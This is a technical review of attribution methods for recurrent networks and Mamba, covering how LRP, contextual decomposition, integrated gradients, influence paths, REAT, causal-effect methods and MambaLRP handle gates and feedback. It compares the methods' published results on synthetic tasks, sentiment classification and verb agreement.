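The proportional rule is unstable when the gate and the signal nearly cancel in the denominator, although they don't cancel in the product. In the sentiment experiments it needed a stabiliser of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. Both the proportional and the absolute-value rule also divide relevance according to the relative sizes of the gate and the signal, which makes little sense for a product. For example, a gate of 1 leaves its signal unchanged, but it receives 80 per cent of the relevance when the signal is 0.25.

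Signal-take-all assigns no relevance to an input that matters only because it opens a gate, while the other three rules assign it some. None of the four can credit an input for closing a gate, because the product is then close to zero and LRP has almost no relevance to divide. If a word erases the cell's content by closing the forget gate, LRP assigns almost no relevance through that product to either the word or the erased content. Finding the word's influence requires a comparison with a run in which the gate stayed open.

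The signal-take-all rule comes from Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They argued that the rule still accounts for the gate, because the gate has already determined the size of the product in the forward pass, and therefore how much relevance the product receives from the units above. The gate does affect how much relevance reaches the signal, but the rule gives no relevance to whatever set the gate.

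The later LSTM chapter by Arras and colleagues adds a mathematical argument for the rule that gives the gate no relevance. It models the relevance of the product as a constant times the sigmoid of the gate's input times the tanh of the signal's input, and expands this function around the nearest point where it equals zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point, and the gate's term in the expansion disappears. The result is exact if the signal's function is linear or a ReLU, but with a tanh the first-order terms may not add up to the relevance. The argument also depends on accepting a zero signal as the right reference point.

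### An event that acts through a gate

The same chapter describes a case where signal-take-all misses something important. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, but the coins count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. The reward arrives at the end of the episode. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM to predict this reward from the sequence of states and actions, then used LRP to trace the prediction back to individual events.

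This LSTM had no forget or output gates. Its signal depended only on the current input, and its input gate depended only on the fed-back outputs. The network learned to record that the agent had the moneybag and to use that record to open the input gate of a coin counter. The signal-take-all rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional and half-half rules also assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the actions that led to it.

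The heatmaps cover only a couple of sequences, but the network's wiring makes the mechanism clear. Signal-take-all in effect detaches the gates, which removes the route by which the moneybag made later coins count. It still assigns relevance to the coins for what they added to the cell. The half-half rule restores that route, although in this experiment a little relevance remained at the input gate of the first step. A similar choice arises in gated state-space models such as Mamba.

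### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, took another approach, called contextual decomposition. The user picks a word or phrase, and the method then runs forward through the sentence, splitting each state into two parts:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

βₜ contains what comes from the phrase alone, and γₜ contains everything that involves other words. The cell state has a similar split. The output weights turn the final β into the phrase's score.

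To make the split possible, the method first writes each gate as a sum of contributions from its inputs. For two inputs y₁ and y₂ to a tanh, the contribution of y₁ is

½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

This averages the effect of adding y₁ first and adding it second. The method then multiplies out the products. Suppose a gate of 0.7 consists of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.4 from other words, while a signal of 0.7 consists of 0.5 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words. Their product is 0.49. The phrase alone accounts for 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The remaining 0.34 goes to γ, including 0.26 from interaction between the phrase and its context.

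Contextual decomposition assigns the whole interaction to the context, whereas LRP-half would divide the product equally between gate and signal. If an early word opens a gate for a later one, neither word gets credit for the combination when scored alone, but a phrase containing both does. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because they found that doing so did not improve the results.

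In a review with the words "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the gradient, IG and two other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. On film reviews, its word scores correlated at 0.76 with the coefficients of a simple word-counting model, compared with 0.72 for IG and at most 0.51 for the others. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* objects that a model that ignores word order is a poor standard for an LSTM, which can use word order. This seems right to me only in that agreement with such a model cannot test interactions between words, which the method was developed to capture.

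### Adding and subtracting two numbers

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* also included a test in which the correct attributions are known from the task. Each input was a sequence of vectors with two entries. At most positions, one entry held a random number and the other held 0. At two positions, a and b, the entries were swapped. The network had to either add the numbers at a and b or subtract the second from the first. The first number therefore contributes positively in both tasks, the second contributes positively in addition and negatively in subtraction, and all the other numbers contribute nothing.

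Each network had a single memory cell, a linear output without a bias, and 17 parameters. The researchers trained them on sequences of 4 to 10 positions and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14. For each task, they collected 50 networks that solved it with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The table gives the average correlation between each number and its attribution, and the share of total absolute attribution that fell on the two relevant positions. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records the change in the output.

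| Method | Addition: first, second number | Share | Subtraction: first, second number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.979, −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.8% | 0.990, −0.690 | 25.4% |
| LRP-prop | 0.008, 0.101 | 18.1% | 0.031, −0.084 | 15.0% |
| LRP-abs | 0.070, 0.124 | 18.0% | 0.012, −0.230 | 15.1% |
| LRP-half | 0.290, 0.515 | 54.1% | 0.077, −0.289 | 42.3% |
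| LRP-all | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.95% | 0.985, −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.9% | −0.259, −0.500 | 49.4% |

Gradient × input, occlusion, LRP-all and contextual decomposition pass the addition test, but only gradient × input and LRP-all also pass the subtraction test. Spreading relevance equally over 13 or 14 positions would put about 15 per cent on the two relevant numbers, so the proportional and absolute-value rules barely locate them.

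Addition does not depend on the order of the numbers, but for subtraction the network has to remember whether a number has already appeared. The paper suggests that occlusion fails because the network was never trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing. For contextual decomposition, it suggests that the gates may saturate, which would make it inaccurate to approximate them as a sum. The experiment did not test either explanation.

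The test favored Gradient × input because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers. It also favored LRP-all, because with a single cell the numbers have to enter through the signal. The LSTM chapter by Arras and colleagues reports that LRP-all's results get worse with more memory cells, possibly because the gates then store some of the numbers. The test left out IG because earlier comparisons had found it inferior. It provides good evidence against methods that fail it, but little evidence that the others work in networks where gates carry the information.

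### Sentiment in film reviews

The same paper compared the methods on a trained sentiment classifier with two LSTMs, one reading each sentence forwards and the other backwards. The classifier chose among five classes, from very negative to very positive, and classified 46.3 per cent of sentences correctly. Such a network has no correct attributions to compare against, so the researchers deleted up to three words per sentence in order of their attribution scores and measured the change in accuracy. They scaled the results so that random deletion scored 0 and deletion by an occlusion score based on predicted probabilities scored 100.

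For sentences the classifier got right, deleting the highest-scoring words first gave 97 for LRP-all, 92 for contextual decomposition, 66 for gradient × input and 35 for the squared gradient. The proportional rule reached 15, and the absolute-value and half-half rules did no better than chance, at −1 and −3. For sentences it got wrong, deleting the lowest-scoring words first gave 49 for LRP-all, 36 for contextual decomposition and 31 for gradient × input.

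This test favours occlusion, which itself works by removing words. It is more informative about LRP-all, because deleting a word changes the gates as well as the signals. LRP-all came close to occlusion on the first set of sentences, even though it ignores the routes through the gates. Perhaps mostly the same words mattered through the gates as through the signals, in which case LRP-all could rank the words correctly even if the sizes of their scores were wrong.

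*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (Poerner, Schütze and Roth, 2018) also cites earlier work suggesting that LRP does poorly on LSTMs when the gates take part in the backward pass. The moneybag is a counterexample, but it comes from a network with a modified architecture. For standard LSTMs, the evidence from these years favours signal-take-all, at least for finding the most important words.

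### Hand-built networks

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, went a step further and set the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so that he knew how they worked as well as what they should output. All four solved their tasks perfectly:

- A counting network decided whether a string had more a's than b's, by adding to its cell for each a and subtracting for each b.
- A second network used seven counters to detect whether a string contained ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between.
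- A third did the same job by imitating a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.
- The last kept a stack of open brackets and predicted which closing bracket should come next.

Hao tested occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient × input, IG with a zero baseline, and LRP with the signal-take-all rule. Each produced wrong heatmaps for at least some of the networks. Gradient × input and IG matched his expectations on the counting task, but no method did so on all four tasks.

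Some failures came from cancellation. In the counting task, the plain gradient's values for the two entries of each input vector were equal and opposite, so every letter scored zero when Hao added them. LRP gave zero to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. The counter returns to zero after such a stretch, so LRP passes no relevance further back. The same thing happened in the one-unit loop, where the fed-back contribution cancelled the direct one.

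In the seven-counter network, LRP missed the first letter of a pair. In the string acb, the a lets the later b raise the counter for completed pairs but does not raise it itself, much as the moneybag lets the coins count. Occlusion and gradient × input had a different problem, giving both a's in aacb a score of zero. Removing one a leaves the other to complete the pair, so neither is necessary on its own.

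Saturation caused further errors. When Hao increased the scale of the counters' inputs, gradient × input eventually gave only zeros, while IG still produced nonzero scores. But IG's heatmaps differed visibly between networks whose counters used almost identical step sizes, because IG guarantees equal scores only for identical functions. In the bracket network, saturation made all three gradient-based methods give only zeros. LRP found the matching bracket, though it often highlighted other open brackets too.

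Attribution through feedback fails most clearly on the finite-state network. Its forget gate clears the cell at every step, so the network can carry information forward only through the fed-back output h. When explaining the predicted class, the plain gradient, gradient × input and LRP scored only the last letter, and IG's scores followed no obvious pattern. Hao then repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no pair remained. On average, random deletion removed 96.1 per cent of the string, and the best possible choice removed 42.7 per cent. On the finite-state network, occlusion removed 52.6 per cent and every other method removed about 95 or 96 per cent. On the seven-counter network, which gave the same answers, IG removed only 47.5 per cent.

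Hao's weights make the gates far more extreme than a solution requires. In the counting network, he varied the number m that sets how close the gates are to fully open. At m = 12, LRP left balanced opening stretches blank in 99.8 per cent of test strings. At m = 7, where the gates were at 0.999 and accuracy was still 100 per cent, the figure fell to 22 per cent. LRP may therefore produce fewer blank heatmaps for trained networks with less saturated gates. But Hao points out that users of a trained LSTM usually don't know whether it works more like a counter or a finite-state machine, so they cannot tell which methods suit it.

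## Recurrent networks: separating the routes from an input to the output

A word's attribution score doesn't show whether a trained LSTM works more like Hao's counter or his finite-state machine, because that depends on the routes the word's influence takes through the network. The gradient of an unrolled LSTM is a sum over those routes, so one way to find out is to compute each term separately. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) does this for a model that has to choose between verb forms such as "run" and "runs".

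### One term for each route

In "the boys behind the tree run", the verb must agree with "boys". The word "tree" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that stands between the subject and the verb. Lu and colleagues defined the output as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Their baseline replaced the vector for "boys" with the midpoint between the vectors for "boy" and "boys", so that moving from the baseline to the input changes the noun's grammatical number and little else. IG then attributes the whole rise in the output to the subject's number.

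The next step is to expand the gradient by the chain rule at every point on the line from the baseline w⁰ to the input w:

attribution of a route = (w − w⁰) · average over the line of [product of the local slopes along the route]

Lu and colleagues require the influences of all the routes to add up to the input's whole influence. Their formula satisfies this because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But it must multiply the slopes along each route before averaging. For example, if a route has two links, and both have a slope of 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, the route's influence averages ½, whereas multiplying the two average slopes would give ¼.

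The links in this graph connect whole gates and states, not individual units. Within one layer and one step, an input can reach the output h by four routes: through the output gate, or through the cell state by way of the forget gate, the input gate or the signal. Two layers therefore have 4 × 4 = 16 routes if the verb comes straight after the subject. Each word between them adds routes through the fed-back cell states and outputs. There are 152 routes with one word in between, 6,946 with three and 41,561 with four. By the same count, ten words would give more than a billion routes.

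Unless the verb comes straight after the subject, all of these routes pass through at least one fed-back state. In that case there is no direct influence to separate from feedback, but the decomposition can still separate one kind of feedback from another.

### The subject's route and the attractor's

The model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia articles to predict the next word. In every type of sentence, the same route carried the most positive attribution on average. It enters the first layer through the signal, passes through that layer's cell state and output at the same step, and enters the second layer through its signal. It then stays in the second layer's cell state until the model has to predict the verb. The route uses only the additive kind of feedback and does not go through any gate or fed-back output h.

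The route's share of the positive attribution falls as the sentence gets longer. When the verb comes straight after the subject, the share is 47 per cent for singular subjects and 33 per cent for plural ones. These shares fall to 10 and 5 per cent with a phrase like "behind the tree" in between, and to 7 and 3 per cent with an additional adverb. Three per cent is more than a thousand times an equal share among 41,561 routes, but it leaves 97 per cent of the positive attribution on other routes, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that their contribution is insignificant. Negative routes may cancel much of this, though the published shares don't show how much.

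The intervening noun had the same main route, starting from its own position. The table covers the sentences with an intervening phrase and no adverb.

| Subject, noun | Main route's share, from the subject | Sentences in which the noun favours the correct verb | Main route's share, from the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 10% of positive | 82% | 31% of positive |
| singular, plural | 10% of positive | 23% | 24% of negative |
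| plural, singular | 5% of positive | 6% | 28% of negative |
| plural, plural | 5% of positive | 95% | 31% of positive |

An attractor adds a contribution with the opposite sign to the subject's, and the model picks the wrong verb if that contribution is large enough. The share of the subject's main route is the same whether or not the nouns agree. Lu and colleagues report that the attractor's contribution is smaller in magnitude than the subject's, even though its routes have larger shares. Those shares are larger because the attractor's influence divides among only 16 routes.

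Splitting every gate into its 650 units would create far too many routes to list. Path refinement avoids this by first choosing the best gate-level route and then splitting only part of it, in this case the stretch in the second layer's cell state. The forget gate works entry by entry, so each unit of the cell state feeds only itself at the next step, and the stretch has only 650 routes. However, refinement can't find important units off the chosen route.

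Two units stood out in every condition, and Lakretz and colleagues had already identified the same two by setting units to zero one at a time. They had linked one to singular subjects and the other to plural subjects, whereas Lu and colleagues found that each unit matters for both singular and plural subjects. The results may differ because setting a unit to zero isn't neutral if the network represents "no number" by some other value.

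### Keeping and removing a route

To check the attributions, Lu and colleagues let some of the network's signals and gates respond to each sentence and fixed the others at their average over all sentences. A noun's main route depends on two signals, one in each layer, at the step where the model reads the noun. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs; guessing would give 50. The first five columns of figures are for sentences without an adverb.

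| What still responds to the sentence | Sing., sing. | Sing., plural | Plural, sing. | Plural, plural | Mean | Mean with adverb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95 | 74 | 80 | 97 | 87 | 96 |
| Only the subject's route | 71 | 75 | 69 | 68 | 70 | 69 |
| Only the noun's route | 77 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 48 | 50 |
| Only these two routes | 93 | 64 | 40 | 76 | 68 | 71 |
| All but the subject's signals | 77 | 36 | 24 | 66 | 51 | 55 |
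| All but the noun's signals | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 93 | 99 |

On its own, the subject's route recovers a little over half of the full model's advantage over guessing in the shorter sentences and about two fifths in the longer ones. That is a lot for one route among thousands, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that the route is enough to maintain performance.

Fixing the subject's two signals reduces accuracy to roughly chance level. This is weaker evidence for the main route than it looks, because fixing them cuts every route that uses either signal, which in the shorter sentences is 2,152 of the 6,946 routes from the subject. Keeping only the two signals does isolate a single route, because all the gates and later signals are then constant.

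Fixing the noun's signals has the clearest effect in sentences with an attractor, where it raises accuracy from 74 to 94 per cent in one type and from 80 to 92 per cent in the other. It doesn't help when the two nouns agree, and with two plural nouns accuracy falls from 97 to 91 per cent. These results confirm the signs that the attributions gave to the noun's influence.

### Finding the strongest route without listing them all

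*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find the strongest route in a single backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each route and adds the results where routes meet. Taking the maximum instead of adding gives the slope of the strongest route. In the one-unit loop with a = 0.5, the three routes from x have slopes of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their sum is the gradient, 1.75, and their maximum is 1, the slope of the direct route.

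The shortcut works because ab + ac = a(b + c), so the algorithm can combine routes at a node before it multiplies by the slopes they share. The maximum works the same way, since max(ab, ac) = a · max(b, c) as long as a isn't negative. Mathematicians call a pair of operations with this and a few other properties a semiring. The rule fails when a slope is negative. For example, −1 × max(2, 3) is −3, but max(−1 × 2, −1 × 3) is −2. Du and colleagues therefore keep both the most positive and the most negative route at each node and swap them when a slope is negative. With a = −0.5, this would return 1 for the direct route and −0.5 for the route that goes round the loop once.

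Computation grows with the number of links rather than the number of routes, so length alone doesn't make a sentence impractical to analyze. But the strongest single route can be misleading. Du and colleagues trace routes through individual units, while Lu and colleagues add up all the units in a gate. If one gate has a single route worth 3 and another has ten routes worth 1 each, the strongest route goes through the first gate, even though the second contributes 10 in total.

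The published tests used transformers, which have no loop within one forward pass, so they support the algorithm but don't show how it handles feedback. The first test used a one-layer network that had learned to report whether the first number in a list of ten appears again. Attention compares a "query" from one position with a "key" from each of the others, so a sensible solution would match the first number's query with the key of its repetition. The strongest routes did run through that query and key.

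The second test returned to verb agreement, using 670 sentences with attractors and a six-layer version of the language model BERT. The strongest routes from the subject mostly bypassed attention until the last layer, where 76 per cent of their gradient went through the keys. Attractors showed a similar pattern with smaller values. As in the LSTM, the routes from the subject and the attractor were much the same but differed in strength.

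Another choice of operations gives the entropy of the routes, which measures how evenly the gradient spreads over them. Du and colleagues expected harder tasks to spread it more widely, but their experiments on artificial tasks clearly contradicted this. The method is also slow, and computing all three quantities for one sentence could take several minutes.

### What a step adds and what later steps keep

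A coarser split needs neither a list of routes nor a backward pass. A different group, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, divided the final state into the evidence each word added, reduced by whatever share the network later forgot. Their method, REAT, assumes that the state follows the rule

hₜ = αₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (new evidence at step t)

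where αₜ is the share of the old state that the network keeps. The new evidence is then hₜ − αₜhₜ₋₁, and the score for a word is this evidence multiplied by all the later α's and by the output weights.

The one-unit loop shows why forgetting matters. Its state went from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5, so a naive method that credits each step with the change in the state would assign 2, 1 and 0.5. With α = 0.5, REAT assigns the correct contributions of 0.5, 1 and 2, which are the naive scores in reverse order. Both sets of scores add up to 3.5, and any other values of α would also give that total if the starting state is zero, because the terms cancel in pairs. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the α's are right.

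The rule is exact for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with the GRU's update gate serving as α. For an LSTM the rule is approximate, because Du and colleagues ignore the tanh between the cell state and the output, which gives αₜ = fₜoₜ/oₜ₋₁. This value can exceed 1, so it isn't always a share. For example, it is 3.6 when the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

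REAT also scores phrases, which the paper presents as a way to handle combinations such as "not dislike". However, a phrase's score is algebraically equal to the sum of its words' scores. Context affects these scores only because the evidence a word adds depends on the network's state when it reads the word. If an early word changes the gates at a later step, the later word gets the credit, just as the coins got the credit for the moneybag under the signal-take-all rule. REAT thus separates the influence that a state carries forward from all other influence, but it doesn't trace that other influence back to its source.

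The researchers took 142 film reviews with two clauses joined by "but", deleted the clause with the higher score, and measured the fall in the predicted probability. For the LSTM, the average fall was 0.318 with REAT, 0.253 with IG, 0.207 with the naive method and 0.199 with gradient × input. For the GRU, where the decomposition is exact, it was 0.311 with REAT, 0.301 with gradient × input and 0.213 with the naive method. The GRU difference between REAT and gradient × input is too small to mean much on 142 texts, but accounting for forgetting clearly improves on the naive method.

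### Average causal effects

All of these scores describe one input at a time. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, asked instead what setting an input to a given value does to the output on average. They treat the network as a causal model, with an equation for each unit, and define the average causal effect as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

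Here do(xᵢ = α) means setting xᵢ to α regardless of the value it would naturally take, and E averages over the other inputs. The baseline is the average of the first term over the range of xᵢ.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue against IG using the function y = ab with a baseline of (2, 2). IG attributes about 3.5 to a for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for the input (3, 100), although a is 3 in both. They call this misleading, but raising a from 2 to 3 does add much more to the product when b is 100. The average causal effect of a would be the same for both inputs because it averages over b, so it is better suited than IG to describing the function as a whole, but less suited to explaining why a particular input produced its output.

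Averaging over the training data for every value of every input would be slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the average output from the means μ and covariances Σ of the inputs, as f(μ) + ½ · trace(∇²f(μ) · Σ), where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. In a feedforward network, setting one input doesn't change the others, so their means and covariances can be computed directly from the training data. The same is true of an unrolled recurrent network if its outputs don't feed back into its inputs.

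If an output becomes the next input, intervening on one input also changes later inputs. Suppose a network remembers x₁, outputs y₁ = 2x₁, reads y₁ as its next input x₂, and then outputs y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 raises y₂ by 7 if x₂ responds, but only by 1 if x₂ keeps its recorded value. Statistics from the recorded data would give the smaller figure. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead set the input's value in each training sequence, let the network continue from its own outputs, and calculate the means and covariances from the resulting sequences. This estimates the total effect, but it requires rerunning the network on the whole training set for each value.

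Computing the effect both ways would separate out the influence that returns through outputs, which is 6 of the 7 here. The remaining 1 is direct only in the sense that it doesn't return through outputs, since it still depends on the network's memory of x₁.

In one experiment, only the first three values of each sequence indicated the correct class. A GRU with a single hidden unit reached 98.94 per cent accuracy. The average causal effects of the three values were 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while IG gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. Replacing the third value with noise changed none of a million predictions and left the average error the same to five decimal places, so the causal effect of 0 seems right and IG's 0.2 seems too high. The evidence on the first two values is mixed. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed only 9, but replacing the second raised the average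 error slightly more.

A second experiment tested feedback through outputs, using an LSTM trained to predict flight data step by step from its own earlier predictions. For a landing on a slippery runway, acceleration, pitch and roll had strong average causal effects on lateral acceleration one minute after touchdown, from up to seven seconds earlier. This agreed with the flight recorder report, and the map for a normal flight lacked this pattern. IG's maps for the two flights looked much more alike. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on visual inspection of maps for two flights, and the correct effects are unknown.

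### Effects that run through other input features

Reddy and colleagues claim that IG captures only direct effects, but the indirect effects they have in mind run through links between inputs. Their example is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the world, status affects income partly by affecting education, but the network has no link from status to education. Suppose the network computes y = x₁ + x₂, while in the world x₂ = 2x₁. IG uses a slope of 1 for x₁, but raising x₁ by 1 in the world would also raise x₂ by 2, so the network's prediction would rise by 3.

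The claim is correct for effects of this kind, which matter for fairness. Someone might accept that status affects predicted income through education but object to a direct effect. IG does include feedback inside a network, as it did in the one-unit loop, so the claim doesn't extend to that feedback. When an LSTM reads a review, IG leaves out only the fact that a reviewer who had started with a different word would probably have continued differently. That influence runs through the reviewer, and no link in the network represents it.

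Reddy and colleagues also list the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues as capturing only direct effects. This is true for feedforward networks, but the version for networks that take their own outputs as inputs lets later inputs change in response to earlier ones.

To include the missing effects, Reddy and colleagues' method, ante-hoc causal explanations (AHCE), adds trainable links between the inputs, following a causal graph that the user supplies. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the new links stay fixed while the rest of the network learns from the data as usual. In the second, the whole network learns, and each input with causes in the graph takes a value computed from those causes. Training penalizes differences between this value and the data. The method needs at least part of the true graph and assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the others.

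In an artificial dataset with known effects, W was a random number between 0 and 1, Z was W/2, X was −W − Z and Y was X³ + log(Z²), with a little noise added to Z, X and Y. W therefore affects Y only through X and Z. The table gives each method's average error in estimating total effects on this dataset and three others.

| Method | Artificial data | Car fuel economy | Lung cancer | Protein signalling |
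|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Average causal effect | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| AHCE | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

AHCE has the lowest average error in every column, but some of these results are stronger than others. On the lung cancer data, its error varied by ±0.33, far more than its lead of 0.02 over causal Shapley values, which average an input's effect over different sets of other inputs. The true graph for the car data is unknown, so Reddy and colleagues drew one from domain knowledge and asked GPT-3.5 to check its links. The "true" effects are therefore only as accurate as that graph. Removing the new links tests their contribution more directly. On the artificial data, this raised the error for W from 0.04 to 0.08 and left the error for X at 0.10, as expected, since X has no indirect effect.

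The results for indirect effects alone are much less favourable. AHCE's average error was 1.67, compared with 1.72 for causal Shapley values, and it did slightly worse than them on a second measure of error. For W, AHCE's error was 3.09 for the indirect effect but only 0.04 for the total effect, although the two effects are the same in the data because W has no direct effect on Y. Either the two sets of results use different scales, or the network learned a false direct effect that largely cancels the error in the indirect one. In the second case, AHCE can estimate a total effect accurately while dividing it wrongly between the two routes.

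## Mamba: attribution through a state-space recurrence

An LSTM sets its gates partly from its own fed-back output. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed a recurrent model whose gates depend only on the layer's input, as a faster alternative to transformers for long sequences. Its core is the selective state-space layer:

hₜ = Aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ · xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Aₜ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, Bₜ how much of the input it writes into the state, and Cₜ how it reads the state out. Earlier state-space models used the same three values at every step, whereas Mamba computes them from xₜ. A single number, the step size, controls much of this behavior. When it is large, the layer clears the state and writes the new input, and when it is small, the layer keeps the state and ignores the input.

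An input to a Mamba layer adds content to the state and also affects how much of the state the layer keeps and reads. This second influence is the selection route. Gu and Dao tested its importance with a task in which a network has to copy certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A simple network reached 18.3 per cent accuracy with fixed parameters and 97.0 per cent with input-dependent parameters.

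Within one layer, the selection route doesn't pass through the fed-back state. In a stack of layers it can, because an upper layer's input already contains information that lower layers carried forward from earlier tokens. An early token can then open or close the gates for a later one.

### Where gradient × input breaks conservation

A Mamba block sends its input down two branches. One applies a short convolution, the SiLU activation function and the selective layer. The other applies a linear map and a SiLU. The block then multiplies the two results. *MambaLRP* identifies three operations in this block where gradient × input fails to conserve relevance, and changes the backward pass at each.

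The SiLU is y = x · σ(x). If the slope from y to the output is 1, the relevance of y is y itself, but gradient × input gives x a score of y + σ′(x) · x², which is too large by the second term. At x = −2, the activation is −0.24 but the score is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. MambaLRP detaches σ(x), so the backward pass treats the SiLU as multiplication by a constant and x receives exactly the relevance of y.

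In the selective layer, the gradient also follows the routes from xₜ through Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ. If θₜ stands for these three parameters and f for the output, the surplus is

Σₜ (∂f/∂θₜ) · (∂θₜ/∂xₜ) · xₜ

MambaLRP detaches all three parameters, which removes this term and restores conservation. But the term is the only part of the gradient that captures how the input affects the output through selection, so the attributions leave out that effect.

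Once the SiLU and the selective layer are made linear in this way, both branches are proportional to the block's input, so their product counts the relevance twice. MambaLRP corrects this by treating half of the product as a constant, which gives half of the relevance to each branch. The user then runs gradient × input on the modified network, which still takes one forward and one backward pass. Conservation remains approximate because biases absorb some of the relevance.

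Once the parameters are constants, the state is a plain sum over the inputs:

h_T = Σₛ (A_T · … · Aₛ₊₁) · Bₛ · xₛ

For a single layer with given gates, this separates the direct term, s = T, from the fed-back terms exactly, as in the one-unit linear loop. For a whole block, the separation also depends on splitting relevance equally at the output gate. This split sends half of the block's relevance through the gate branch, which bypasses the recurrence, regardless of the gate's value.

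### A token that overwrites another

Gu and Dao show that, in its simplest form, the selective layer reduces to a single gate:

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + gₜ · vₜ

Suppose each token has two entries, a content v and a signal s that sets the gate to g = σ(s − 1.1). The first token is (16, 0) and the second is (2, 2.2), so the gates are 0.25 and 0.75. The state goes from 0 to 4, then to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5, which is the output.

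| Method | First token | Second token: content | Second token: selection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1.5 | −0.82 | 1.68 |
| Gates detached, as in MambaLRP | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| IG from zero inputs | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Detaching the gates makes the scores add up to the output, but it attributes most of the output to the second token, even though replacing that token with (0, 0) raises the output from 2.5 to 3. The second token added 1.5 but also erased 2 more of the first token's content than a zero token would have. If the second token's content were 0, the detached method would give it a score of 0, although replacing it with (0, 0) would raise the output from 1 to 3.

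Gradient × input captures the erasure only through the gate's slope at one point, so its total is wrong. IG gives the second token 0.5 overall, which is also the average of the token's effects when the first token is absent (+1.5) and when it is present (−0.5).

### How well MambaLRP ranks words and pixels

*MambaLRP* mainly tests attributions by removing words or pixels step by step and tracking the model's score for its predicted class. It takes the area under the resulting curve when the least relevant features are removed first and subtracts the area when the most relevant are removed first. A larger difference means a better attribution. The table covers film reviews and medical biographies, both with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, and photographs with a vision version of Mamba.

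| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.106 | −0.634 | −0.018 |
| IG | 0.216 | 1.065 | 1.217 |
| MambaAttr | 0.626 | 3.006 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.961 | 3.456 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 4.234 | 4.715 |

MambaAttr rewrites the recurrence as an attention matrix and combines that matrix with gradients. MambaLRP outperforms MambaAttr and the other methods in every column of the table. Gradient × input does no better than random scores.

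Dropping the rules one at a time shows that the rule for the selective layer matters most. On the photographs, the score falls from 4.715 to 0.144 without that rule, to 4.022 without the rule for the output gate and to 4.618 without the rule for the SiLU. The selective-layer rule detaches the parameters, and so ignores selection even though the model is built around it. The alternative in this comparison was the raw slope through the parameters, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. The result favours detaching over that slope, but does not show whether a better account of selection would do better still.

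For the output gate, *MambaLRP* also tried detaching the gate and passing all the relevance to the recurrent branch. This scored 3.592 on the photographs, compared with 4.715 for the equal split. In standard LSTMs, the evidence favoured giving all the relevance to the signal, so the better product rule seems to depend on the architecture.

The same paper uses MambaLRP to examine how a language model finds a passkey in a long text. In one example, the model correctly produced "300", the second part of the passkey 6300. MambaLRP assigned the relevance to an unrelated sentence about a room 6300 near the start of the text, which suggests that the model copied the number from that sentence instead of from the passkey. Removing the sentence would have tested this more directly.

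*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent test on VideoMamba, a video classifier. Its method, also called READ, computes the terms of the sum for h_T during the forward pass. It also holds the parameters fixed, so it ignores selection. On the small VideoMamba model, MambaLRP was better at ranking regions within frames on all three datasets. READ was better at ranking whole frames on two of the three, with scores of 0.298 and 0.253 on instructional videos but only 0.144 and 0.139 on the other dataset.

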